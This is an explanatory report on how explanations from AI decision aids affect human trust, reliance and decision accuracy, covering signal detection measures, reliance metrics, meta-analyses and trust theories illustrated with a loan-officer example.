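# How AI explanations affect human reliance: the competing theories and how to test them

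## Advice, explanations, trust and reliance: the basic terms

In an AI-advised decision, an AI system recommends an answer, sometimes with an explanation, and a person decides. Dermatologists make such decisions when software labels a mole as suspicious, as do judges who see a risk score before ruling on bail. The decision is left to a person partly for legal and ethical reasons and partly in the hope of better decisions, since someone who spots and overrides the AI's mistakes will do better than the AI alone. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call this a central promise of keeping a human in the loop, but add that in practice people often cannot tell which recommendations are wrong. Explanations are supposed to help them tell, but experiments have produced mixed results, and researchers have proposed several theories about when explanations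 help.

### One loan application, step by step

A bank's loan officer might receive an application to borrow €12,000 over four years. The bank's software uses the application and credit history to estimate a 31% chance of default, and recommends refusal because the bank's limit is 20%. The officer sees the recommendation next to the file and either follows or overrides it. Whether the advice was right depends on whether the applicant would have repaid the loan, and nobody finds out if the officer refuses. Experimenters avoid this problem by reusing old cases with known outcomes.

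The recommendation may come alone or with an explanation, which is information about why the AI gave the advice or why the officer should accept it. A feature-based explanation shows which parts of the input counted for or against the answer, and how much. Here, starting from an average default rate of 16%, existing debts add 14 percentage points, a missed payment adds 6, and eight years in the same job take off 5. An example-based explanation shows similar past cases and their outcomes, for instance that three of the five closest matches in the bank's records defaulted. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the answer, for instance that the software would have recommended approval if the applicant had €4,000 less existing debt. A rationale gives reasons in ordinary language, for instance that the applicant already spends much of her income on repayments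 and missed one last year, so a new loan would leave little room for a setback.

The advice and its chance of being wrong are the same each time, but each explanation gives the officer different information. Suppose the applicant cleared most of her debts last week and the credit file is out of date. An officer who knows this can see from the feature weights or the counterfactual that the recommendation depends on an outdated figure, and override it. The five similar cases would be of little use to the officer. The rationale might help because it mentions the repayments, but it isn't guaranteed to match the calculation behind the score.

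### Trust, reliance and decision quality

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable to the AI's errors because one expects it to do well, while reliance is the behaviour of following its advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that the decision-maker follows the recommendation. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a bank customer, who may distrust an adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but reject one particular tip. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect reliance, which is why Schoeffer and colleagues treat trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A trust questionnaire therefore cannot replace a record of what people did. In *From Trust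 to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people can express high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

Reliance is also distinct from decision quality. An officer who follows 80 recommendations out of 100 may have picked the right 80 or a poor 80, and the count alone won't show which. For that one needs to know whether each piece of advice was right:

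| | The person follows it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct decision | Wrong decision (underreliance) |
| The advice is wrong | Wrong decision (overreliance) | Correct decision |

The bottom right cell holds only for yes-or-no decisions. A doctor choosing among three possible diagnoses can reject a wrong one and still choose another wrong one.

Some authors define overreliance and underreliance by totals. Schoeffer and colleagues say a person over-relies when she follows more recommendations than the AI gets right, and under-relies when she follows fewer. By that definition, someone can under-rely overall while still following a lot of wrong advice. In this report, the terms always apply case by case: overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice.

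### Discrimination and willingness to follow

How the cases spread over those four cells depends on discrimination, which is how well the person tells right advice from wrong, and on willingness to follow, which is her overall tendency to accept advice whether it is right or wrong. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology for describing how people pick a signal out of noise, gives each of them a number. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, brought it to the human oversight of AI, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use it for taking advice. Let H be the share of right advice that the person follows and F the share of wrong advice that she follows. Then

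d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into the point on the bell curve below which that share of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The conversion stretches the ends of the scale. Going from 50% to 60% raises z by 0.25, while going from 89% to 99% raises it by 1.1.

In the model behind the formulas, each piece of advice gives the person an impression of how sound it is. Right advice looks sounder on average than wrong advice, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The person follows any advice that looks sounder than some cut-off. The distance between the two averages is d′, and c is the position of the cut-off relative to their midpoint. If d′ is zero, right and wrong advice look the same to the person. If c is negative, the cut-off is low and they tend to accept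 advice, while if c is positive, they tend to reject it.

If someone follows all the wrong advice or none of it, z is infinite. The usual correction is to add one half to the count and one to the total, so that 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives this correction for the related task of catching errors in AI-assisted work.

Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. In three alternative scenarios, a person decides all 100 cases with the AI's advice alone, with the advice and explanation A, or with the advice and explanation B.

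| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 80) | 60 | 72 | 68 |
| Wrong answers followed (of 20) | 12 | 18 | 8 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 68 | 74 | 80 |
| H | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| F | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| d′ | 0.42 | 0 | 1.29 |
| c | −0.46 | −1.28 | −0.39 |

Explanation A raises accuracy by six points but eliminates discrimination, because the person now accepts nine in ten of the AI's answers whether they are right or wrong. Since most of the answers are right, she gains more than she loses. An experimenter who recorded only accuracy would count A as a success. Explanation B also raises accuracy, and for a better reason, but the person using it is only as accurate as the AI alone.

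Compared with accepting all the AI's answers, a person gains one correct decision each time she rejects a wrong answer and loses one each time she rejects a right answer. With B she rejects 12 wrong answers and 12 right ones, so she does only as well as the AI. Without an explanation she rejects 8 wrong answers and 20 right ones, so she makes 12 fewer correct decisions than the AI. To beat an AI that is right four times out of five, she has to reject wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which she rejects right ones. This is a minimum requirement for complementary performance, in which person and AI together do better than either does alone.

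Her cut-off also affects how many cases she gets right. If the bell-curve picture holds, someone with B's discrimination who followed about 96% of the right answers and 67% of the wrong ones would get about 83 cases correct, three more than the AI, but she would follow more wrong advice than before. With the weak discrimination of the no-explanation condition, the best policy is to follow practically all the advice. These conclusions assume that both kinds of error are equally bad. If one is worse, the best cut-off changes, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* accordingly defines over-reliance as a cut-off too lenient for the stakes.

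The symbols d′ and c sometimes describe a different judgement. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Their d′ measures how well people detected the theme, and their c measures how much evidence people required before saying it was present. Recommendations lowered c, with or without an explanation, and left d′ roughly unchanged. These results are about judging the theme and don't show how well people told right advice from wrong.

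### How much reliance, and how good

Schoeffer and colleagues make a similar separation without the bell curve. They work out the range of accuracy that is possible for each amount of advice a person follows. If the AI is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20, someone who follows 72 of its answers could get as many as 92 cases correct, if all 72 were right, or as few as 52, if the 72 included all 20 wrong ones. Someone who follows fewer than 60 answers can't beat the AI, however well she chooses, because the top of her range is below 80.

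Through the middle of this space runs a line for people with no discrimination at all. If the AI is right with probability p and the person follows a share *a* of its advice blindly, her expected accuracy is

p·a + (1 − p)(1 − a)

For p = 0.8 this comes to 0.2 + 0.6a. Following 72 of the 100 answers blindly yields about 63 correct decisions, following 90 yields 74, and following all 100 yields 80. Explanation A falls exactly on this line. The line slopes upwards whenever the AI is right more than half the time, so anything that makes people follow the AI more often will improve their accuracy, up to the AI's own level.

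Their illustration uses an AI that is right 70% of the time and a person who blindly follows half its advice, which makes her decisions 50% accurate. One imagined explanation cuts her reliance to 30% and another raises it to 90%. Both raise her accuracy to 60%, so they would look equally effective if only accuracy were reported. But at 30% reliance she follows only correct advice, the best she could do at that level, while at 90% all the advice she rejects is correct, the worst she could do.

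They also propose a score, Q, which runs from 0 at the bottom of the attainable range to 1 at the top. By the formula, when a person follows more answers than the AI gets right, Q is the share of her rejections that were justified. When she follows somewhat fewer, Q is the share of the AI's wrong answers that she rejected. The three conditions above score 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6.

Q seems to depend on the AI's accuracy and so may not be comparable across studies, though Schoeffer and colleagues hold that it is independent of accuracy. Someone who rejects a few answers at random from an AI that is right 80% of the time will be justified in 20% of her rejections, which gives a Q of 0.2. If the AI is right only 57% of the time, the same random behaviour gives a Q of 0.43, even though her d′ is zero in both cases.

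This matters for the experiments they reanalyse. In one, on static and interactive explanations, participants followed 86% to 88% of the advice and scored between 0.22 and 0.29. The AI was right about 67% of the time, so they did slightly worse than if they had rejected all its advice, which would have scored about 0.33. In another experiment, participants scored 0.50 to 0.53 with an AI that was right 57% of the time. They were better at telling right advice from wrong, but part of the gap in scores comes from the difference in the AIs' accuracy.

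The second experiment also provides a real example of explanations that changed reliance without making people better at identifying wrong advice. Participants followed 59.6% of the advice when they saw no explanation, 56.5% when feature-based explanations highlighted gendered words, and 61% when the explanations highlighted only task-relevant words. Accuracy fell slightly with both kinds of explanation.

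### Advice that contradicts the person

All the measures so far count every case in which the final answer matches the AI's, even if the person would have given that answer without the advice. The person who saw no explanation, for example, ended up agreeing with 60 right answers and 12 wrong ones. Suppose that on her own she would have given the AI's answer in 50 of the 80 cases where it was right and in 8 of the 20 where it was wrong. The advice then contradicted her in 42 cases. She switched to the AI's answer in 10 of the 30 where it was right and 4 of the 12 where it was wrong, which is one third both times. She therefore couldn't tell good advice from bad when she disagreed with it, and her d′ of 0.42 came entirely from her own knowledge of the task.

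Schemmer and colleagues designed their measure to avoid this confusion. The person answers first, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. The measure counts only cases where the first answer and the advice disagree. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which she switches to the AI's answer when she was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which she keeps her own answer when she was right and the AI was wrong. They call the pair the appropriateness of reliance, and reserve "appropriate reliance" for results good enough to yield complementary performance.

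The researchers tested the measure on 200 people recruited online and analysed the data from 199. Each participant judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first unaided and then with a text classifier's prediction. A hundred participants saw only the prediction, while the other 99 also saw a feature-based explanation, which coloured the words that had influenced it. The classifier was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on only half of them, which gave them enough wrong advice to study.

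| | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.59% | 38.87% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.87% | 69.45% |
| Trust (scale of 1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.50% | 53.85% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.94% | 56.30% |

Relative AI reliance rose by nine points, which is at the usual threshold of significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance and trust did not change significantly. Accuracy was not significantly higher after advice than before it, so the results did not show complementary performance.

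Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanation did more than make people compliant, since mere compliance would also have lowered self-reliance. The data support this only weakly. The results vary enough that self-reliance could have fallen by up to about ten points, as much as switching to correct advice rose. They also argue that the control group's 72% self-reliance shows that people could recognise wrong advice. But that group switched to the AI's answer in 30% of the cases where it was right and 28% of those where it was wrong. Calculated from the group averages, d′, a measure of how well people told right advice from wrong, was about 0.04 without the explanation and 0.23 with it. The control group's self-reliance therefore reflects a general reluctance to change their minds, which looks like good judgement when the advice is wrong.

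Participants who trusted the AI more accepted more of the right advice that contradicted them, but also more of the wrong advice. The explanation changed participants' behaviour without changing their average trust.

Berger and colleagues found similar stubbornness when they pooled 10 datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on matters from skin cancer to faked videos. When the AI's advice contradicted them, people adopted it 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Taken at face value, those averages give a d′ of 0.43 and a c of about +0.63. The person in the worked example has nearly the same d′ but a negative c, because her figures include all the cases in which she and the AI already agreed. Interpreting c therefore requires knowing which cases were included. In the 16 conditions where people also saw explanations, neither d′ nor c moved in a consistent direction.

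Schemmer and colleagues concede that people who answer before seeing the AI's advice may anchor on that first answer, and that this could explain why their participants so seldom switched to the advice. They add that hotel reviews are hard to judge and that people do little better than chance on them. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to show the advice from the start, because in many workplaces nobody makes an independent judgement first. But in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave an answer before they saw the AI's recommendation.

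## Mixed results and the search for a theory

AI advice usually makes people more accurate. Explaining the advice adds little further accuracy on average, but the effect varies from one experiment to the next. Any theory of how explanations affect reliance has to account for this pattern.

### What an explanation adds

The most direct evidence is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covers 33 studies from 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI). In these studies, people made either-or decisions and saw some kind of explanation while deciding. The comparisons of explained advice with no help involved 4,589 participants, and the comparisons with unexplained advice involved 7,706.

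Haag expresses each result as a standardised mean difference. This is the gap between two groups' average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ. If the standard deviation is ten percentage points, an effect of 0.5 means a gap of five points.

| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
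| Explained against unexplained advice | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| – studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| – studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| – feature-based explanations | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| – example-based explanations | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| – counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

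With that standard deviation, people who get explained advice are about five points more accurate than people who get no help, but only about one point more accurate than people who get unexplained advice.

Even one point may be too high. Haag rated the risk that flaws in design or reporting had biased each study's results, and judged 17 studies to be at low risk, 12 to raise some concerns and four to be at high risk. Common problems were missing details about how researchers assigned people to groups, and the exclusion of participants afterwards. The benefit of explanations was larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, and the three groups differed significantly (p = 0.02). Only four studies were at high risk, but without them the average falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant (p = 0.06). Haag also counts the middle group's effect as significant, although its confidence interval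 includes zero. In the comparison with no help, the low-risk studies had the larger effect, 0.62 against 0.37, though that difference could be due to chance.

The type of explanation made no significant difference either (p = 0.49), which Haag takes as a sign that the best type depends on the task. But the intervals for example-based and counterfactual explanations are wide enough to include effects about twice as large as the feature-based average, so the analysis could have missed a real difference. Haag did not analyse rationales, the kind of explanation that chatbots write, as a separate type.

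An average close to zero could mean that no explanation does much, or that some help while others do harm. About half the variation among Haag's 68 comparisons of explained with unexplained advice goes beyond what chance would produce. If the true effects follow a bell curve, that implies a standard deviation of very roughly 0.2, which would put about a third of them below zero. However, most of the excess variation comes from five comparisons. When Haag removed them, the average barely changed, to 0.10, and the remaining variation was small enough to be due to chance. Removing the results farthest from the average always makes the rest look more alike, so this doesn't prove that the other explanations all work equally well. Still, a few unusual experiments may explain much of the apparent disagreement about accuracy.

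### When people and AI do better together

Helping people perform better is easier than achieving complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people working alone, with an effect size of 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The gain over people working alone may be inflated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies showing such a gain were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the loss.

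The loss depended heavily on who was better at the task. When the AI alone outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

| Accuracy | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
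| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People could beat this AI only if they rejected its wrong answers at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they rejected its right ones. They did this with birds but not with hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging whether to trust themselves or the AI. If so, discrimination depends mostly on what the person already knows.

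The kind of task also mattered. Combinations did worse on decisions, by 0.27, and better on tasks such as writing text or making images, by 0.19, although the gain taken by itself could be due to chance. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to give such features less attention.

That advice goes further than their evidence. The experiments with explanations also differed from those without in task, participants and AI, whereas Haag compared groups within the same experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on other factors, but they had too few studies to check. Feedback may be one such factor. Using the same data, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) found in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*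 that explanations were associated with better results when participants learned the correct answers.

### What averages of accuracy hide

Both meta-analyses pool measures of performance, so they can miss changes in how people rely on an AI.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants saw an AI's prediction either alone or with an explanation from a large language model. Those who saw explanations followed the AI more often, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The researchers separated right from wrong predictions only in an exploratory analysis, so that result needs to be replicated.

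*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Explanations in ordinary language raised the share of cases in which participants correctly followed or correctly overrode the AI, by 2.1 percentage points when the advice came as one combined verdict and by 3.8 points when it came in separate parts. But the explanations' effect on how often participants followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice (p = 0.39). If the AI was right more often than not, greater willingness to follow it could have produced the whole gain.

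Explanations may also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after then seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose, but their accuracy remained far below the 76% the researchers had quoted for the AI. Everyone saw the answer first, so many participants may have made up their minds before they saw the explanation. Even so, a theory that predicts only accuracy would not explain the rise in confidence.

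### Effort, learning and argument

Designers built explanations into AI systems before anyone had a theory of why people would use them. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s that advised on infections, could explain its recommendations, and designers of later expert systems assumed theirs should too. In *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996) used theories of learning to justify providing explanations and set out what researchers should study. Whether people sought explanations might depend on their expertise, the type of explanation and whether they agreed with the system. The explanations might in turn affect how people used them, what people learned, how they perceived the system and how good their judgments were.

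In 1999 Gregor and Benbasat, in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, reviewed the experiments to date and combined three bodies of theory.

The first concerns cognitive effort. People avoid mental work when they can, so Gregor and Benbasat predicted that they would not use explanations that took too much effort to get. They advised designers to show explanations automatically where this would not get in the way, or to put them behind a link, and to explain the case at hand rather than the system in general.

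They used learning theory to predict that people will seek an explanation when the system's output looks odd, when they want to learn, or when they lack knowledge they need to take part in solving the problem. In these cases, a suitably designed explanation should improve both performance and learning.

Their third source was the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which data support a claim, a warrant connects the data to the claim, and backing supports the warrant. In the previous section's loan example, the claim is that the bank should refuse the application. The data are the applicant's debts and missed payment. The warrant is that people with such a record often fail to repay, and the backing is the bank's past loans. Feature weights give the loan officer data, but the officer has to work out the warrant. Gregor and Benbasat predicted that explanations with adequate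 justification would be more persuasive and would increase trust, agreement, satisfaction and acceptance.

These predictions are more specific than a list of factors, but nobody has said how much effort is too much. If people ignore an explanation, a defender of the theory can reply that reading it must have taken too much effort, unless someone measured or fixed the effort beforehand. The predictions can also conflict. A full argument with warrant and backing should be more persuasive, but it also takes longer to read, and Gregor and Benbasat do not settle which effect is stronger in their summary of the theory.

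The prediction from Toulmin's model also counts acceptance as a success. If an explanation only makes advice more persuasive, people will follow more wrong advice as well as more right advice. In signal detection terms, c falls and d′ stays the same. Discrimination would improve only if the justification for wrong advice were visibly weaker than the justification for right advice. The extra reliance on wrong predictions in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* is roughly what persuasion would produce. Participants already followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so reliance on right predictions had less room to increase.

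### A list of variables or a theory

More than 25 years later, reviewers still find the field short of theory. *Theorizing Explanations* (Herz and Klesel, 2026) examined 44 information systems studies with human participants. It found that researchers drew mostly on psychological and cognitive theories and made little use of ideas from other fields, such as the study of organisations. Herz and Klesel consider some of the neglected ideas promising, including the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to think they understand how something works better than they do.

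Reinhard, Li, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 107 experimental studies and similarly concluded that researchers often design and test explanations without reference to any established theory, and that the field has no widely shared framework. The review mentions Toulmin's model, cognitive fit, cognitive load, mental models and several other candidates, but researchers do not agree on which of them explains which results.

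To organize the findings, Reinhard and colleagues adapted a four-stage model from psychology: stimulus, organism, response and consequences. The stimulus is the explanation, including its type and format. The organism stage is what goes on in the person's mind, the response is what the person does or intends to do, and the consequences are the results for the task.

| Stage | Variables |
|---|---|
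| Stimulus | Type of explanation, format |
| Organism: view of the explanation | Quality, understanding, sufficiency of information |
| Organism: view of the AI | Trust, understanding, usefulness, transparency, mental effort, confidence, fairness |
| Response | Acceptance of advice, intention to use the AI, detection of errors |
| Consequences | Task performance, time, engagement |

The person's expertise and thinking style, and the complexity of the task, can alter the links between the stages.

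Whether this counts as a theory depends on the definition. In *The Nature of Theory in Information Systems*, Gregor (2006) uses "theory" broadly enough to include frameworks that only analyse and classify. Gregor also quotes a stricter definition from the organisational researchers Doty and Glick, under which a theory must at least identify constructs, specify the relationships among them, and make those relationships open to refutation.

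Choosing between rival accounts of AI explanations requires the stricter kind of theory. It must specify a mechanism, meaning a process by which the explanation changes what the person does, and the conditions under which the effect should and should not appear. There must also be some possible result that would count against the theory.

Reinhard and colleagues describe their model as a causal chain, and it does specify an order: explanations change perceptions, which change behaviour, which changes results. But instead of a mechanism, the model has ten variables, with no rule for which of them matters in a given case. If feature weights lead the loan officer to follow more wrong advice, one could say that they raised her trust. If she follows less wrong advice, one could say that they improved her understanding, and if nothing changes, that the two effects cancelled out or that she lacked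 the expertise to use the weights. The model is compatible with all of these outcomes, so none of them is evidence against it.

The findings in the review vary just as widely. Many experiments found that explanations increased trust, some found no effect, and a few found a decrease. Results on task performance also conflict. In some studies, people became worse at spotting the AI's errors even though their overall performance improved, as with explanation A in the worked example. Reinhard and colleagues attribute such differences to the design of the explanation, the system and the context, but their model does not specify which designs or contexts should produce which result.

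They illustrate the model with a radiologist who receives heatmaps and counterfactual explanations from several AI agents while looking for lung cancer. Her perceptions of the explanations affect whether she agrees with the agents and whether she notices wrong advice, and the system's complexity may overload her. The example doesn't show whether she would catch more or fewer errors, which a hospital would want to know before buying the system.

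The model still helps researchers form hypotheses, which is the purpose its authors emphasise. For instance, an experimenter can use it as a reminder to measure mental effort as well as trust. Turning it into a theory means committing to particular links, such as the claim that explanations affect reliance only by changing trust. If that claim were true, an explanation that left trust unchanged would also leave reliance unchanged. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, people switched to right advice more often when given explanations, but there was no matching rise in trust. The full model is compatible with this result, because understanding or confidence might have changed instead. The result is weak evidence against the claim about trust, because the change in reliance was only just significant.

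## Trust accounts

Designers often add explanations in the hope that people will trust an AI system more and therefore use it more. As a causal chain, this amounts to three claims:

1. An explanation changes how trustworthy the AI seems.
2. The more trustworthy the AI seems, the more the person trusts it.
3. The more she trusts it, the more of its advice she follows.

A strict trust account adds that explanations affect reliance only through trust. Without this claim, a trust account could be true even if only a small part of the effect came through trust.

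In the loan example, the officer reads that existing debts and a missed payment raised the applicant's risk. She concludes that the software considers sensible factors, becomes more willing to follow it, and refuses the loan. She never has to work out whether this applicant would repay. If she had overridden the software because she knew that most of the debts were gone, her decision would have come from checking the advice and depended little on trust.

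### What trust rests on

The usual starting point is a theory of trust between people. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) sought to separate trust from its causes and effects. They named three qualities that make someone seem trustworthy. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the truster, apart from any selfish motive. Integrity is keeping to principles the truster finds acceptable. Someone can have some of these qualities and lack others. A mentor may be highly skilled and honest, but if he has no attachment to his protégé, she may hesitate to tell him about her mistakes. People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which matters most when they know little about the other party.

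Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to parties who seem to act of their own will. A farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain, they wrote, but does not trust the weather. It isn't obvious that loan software fits this definition any better than the weather does. But a psychological theory of trust can apply to machines even if, as some philosophers hold, nobody can really trust one, because the theory requires only that people treat machines as if they had intentions. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that people do treat them this way.

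Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, adapted the three qualities to machines. They argued that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, or its situation too unpredictable, to understand completely. Ability becomes performance, meaning what the automation does and how reliably. Integrity becomes process, meaning whether the way it works suits the situation. Benevolence becomes purpose, meaning why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that.

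| In people | In automation | The loan officer's question | What an explanation can tell her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | How often does the software predict defaults correctly? | Little, unless it includes a track record |
| Integrity | Process | Does it weigh the right things in the right way? | A good deal, if it matches the real calculation |
| Benevolence | Purpose | What did the bank want it for? | Almost nothing |

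Explanations, especially feature weights and counterfactuals, therefore mostly describe process. Similar past cases come closer to describing performance, but only if the officer can also see what the software recommended in them. An explanation could also reveal something she finds unacceptable, such as a penalty for living in a poor district. That would lower the software's apparent integrity even if the penalty made its predictions more accurate.

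Lee and See expected people to infer one kind of quality from another, for instance to estimate how well a system performs from what they know of how it works. This inference is reasonable but risky, because software can consider sensible factors, such as debts and missed payments, and still get the odds badly wrong.

### From actual to perceived trustworthiness

Trust improves decisions only if people judge accurately how trustworthy the AI is. Mayer and colleagues started from how trustworthy the other party seems and said less about how accurate that impression is. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) fill this gap with their Trustworthiness Assessment Model.

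One account of trust defines a system's actual trustworthiness as how well its characteristics meet a particular person's standards for a particular task, so it differs from person to person. A diagnostic tool that is right 85% of the time may be trustworthy for a novice who is less accurate when working alone, but not for an expert who is more accurate without it. Perceived trustworthiness is the person's own estimate of how well the system meets those standards.

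Nobody can observe actual trustworthiness directly, so people infer it from cues. A cue might be an accuracy figure in the manual, the look of the interface, a colleague's opinion, a company logo or an explanation. Schlicker and colleagues take from personality psychology the idea that such an inference is accurate only under four conditions:

- **Relevance.** The cue has to go together with actual trustworthiness. The software's results on last year's loans are relevant, while the maker's logo is barely so.
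- **Availability.** The person must have access to the cue. If the screen leaves out the date of the credit file, the loan officer cannot take it into account.
- **Detection.** She has to notice it. A date behind an inconspicuous link is available, but she may never see it.
- **Utilization.** She has to interpret the cue correctly and give it the right weight. She might see that the file is three months old and think nothing of it, or let one memorable mistake count for more than a test on thousands of loans.

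In these terms, explainable AI researchers try to make relevant cues available, but that does not guarantee that anyone will notice them or read them correctly. If the relevant cue is missing, the officer can use everything on her screen properly and still be wrong. Schlicker and colleagues would call her assessment justified but inaccurate, and they warn against blaming the user in such cases.

Cues also come from other people. A certification body assesses a system and issues a label, which a manager or user takes as a cue. The label reflects the certifier's standards, so it can mislead someone with different standards.

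### The lens-model equation

The four conditions say what can go wrong but not how much it matters. Schlicker and colleagues build partly on the lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who pictured people as seeing the world through a lens of imperfect cues. Judgment researchers later gave that model an equation, which in simplified form is

accuracy = G × Re × Rs

Suppose the officer rates how sound each of 100 recommendations seems, and the bank later finds out which were right. Accuracy is the correlation between her ratings and whether the recommendations were right, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The other terms come from two weighted sums of the cues. The first uses the weights that best predict whether a recommendation is right, and the second uses the weights that best reproduce the officer's ratings.

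- **Re** is the correlation between the first formula and the truth. It measures how much the cues could reveal to someone who weighed them perfectly.
- **Rs** is the correlation between the officer's formula and her actual ratings. It measures how consistently she applies her own weights.
- **G** is the correlation between the two formulas. It measures how well her weights match the right ones.

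The full equation has another term for knowledge that a weighted sum of the cues leaves out, such as a meaning two cues have only in combination. The simplified version assumes this term is zero.

If Re is 0.7 and Rs is 0.8, accuracy is about 0.50 when G is 0.9 but only 0.17 when G is 0.3. The cues are equally informative and the officer is equally consistent in both cases, but in the second she consistently relies on the wrong cues. If the AI is right four times out of five and the ratings are bell-shaped with equal spread, a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.43, nearly the same as for the person without an explanation in the earlier worked example. A correlation of 0.50 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5.

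Relevance and availability roughly determine Re, while detection and utilization determine G and Rs. A good explanation can add a relevant cue, which raises Re, or draw attention to the right one, which raises G. But an explanation can lower G by distracting people with something attractive but irrelevant. If it raised Re from 0.7 to 0.8 but reduced G from 0.9 to 0.6, the officer's accuracy would fall from 0.50 to 0.38 despite the better information.

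A correlation ignores the general level of the ratings. If the officer raised every rating by one point, her accuracy in this sense would stay the same, although she would probably follow more advice. The equation therefore covers discrimination but not willingness to follow advice. Lee and See drew a similar line between calibration (whether trust matches what the system can do) and resolution (how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability).

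The equation also doesn't specify what the person is judging. Schlicker and colleagues write mainly about the trustworthiness of a whole system, but note that a user must also decide whether a single output is one of the few wrong ones. An officer who knows that the software is right exactly 80% of the time still doesn't know which of the next 100 recommendations to reject. She can use general trust, however accurate, only to decide where to put her cut-off. Her discrimination can improve only if her trust varies from case to case.

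### What the account predicts

Whether an explanation helps should therefore depend on whether it looks better beside right advice than beside wrong advice. In the signal detection model, suppose that an explanation makes advice seem more or less sound by some number of standard deviations. The table starts from the person in the worked example who saw no explanation and used an AI that was right in 80 of 100 cases.

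| | No explanation | +0.5 for all advice | +0.8 if right, +0.2 if wrong | +0.5 if right, −0.5 if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 80) | 60.0 | 70.4 | 74.4 | 70.4 |
| Wrong answers followed (of 20) | 12.0 | 15.5 | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 68.0 | 74.9 | 80.9 | 82.3 |
| d′ | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| c | −0.46 | −0.96 | −0.96 | −0.46 |

An explanation that looks equally good beside right and wrong advice makes people more willing to follow the advice but no better at telling which advice is right. Accuracy still rises by seven points, about as much as with explanation A, but the same explanation would do harm if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time. An explanation that looks somewhat better beside right advice makes people equally willing to follow but more than doubles d′, the measure of how well they tell right advice from wrong.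 One that makes wrong advice look worse also improves discrimination, without making people more compliant overall.

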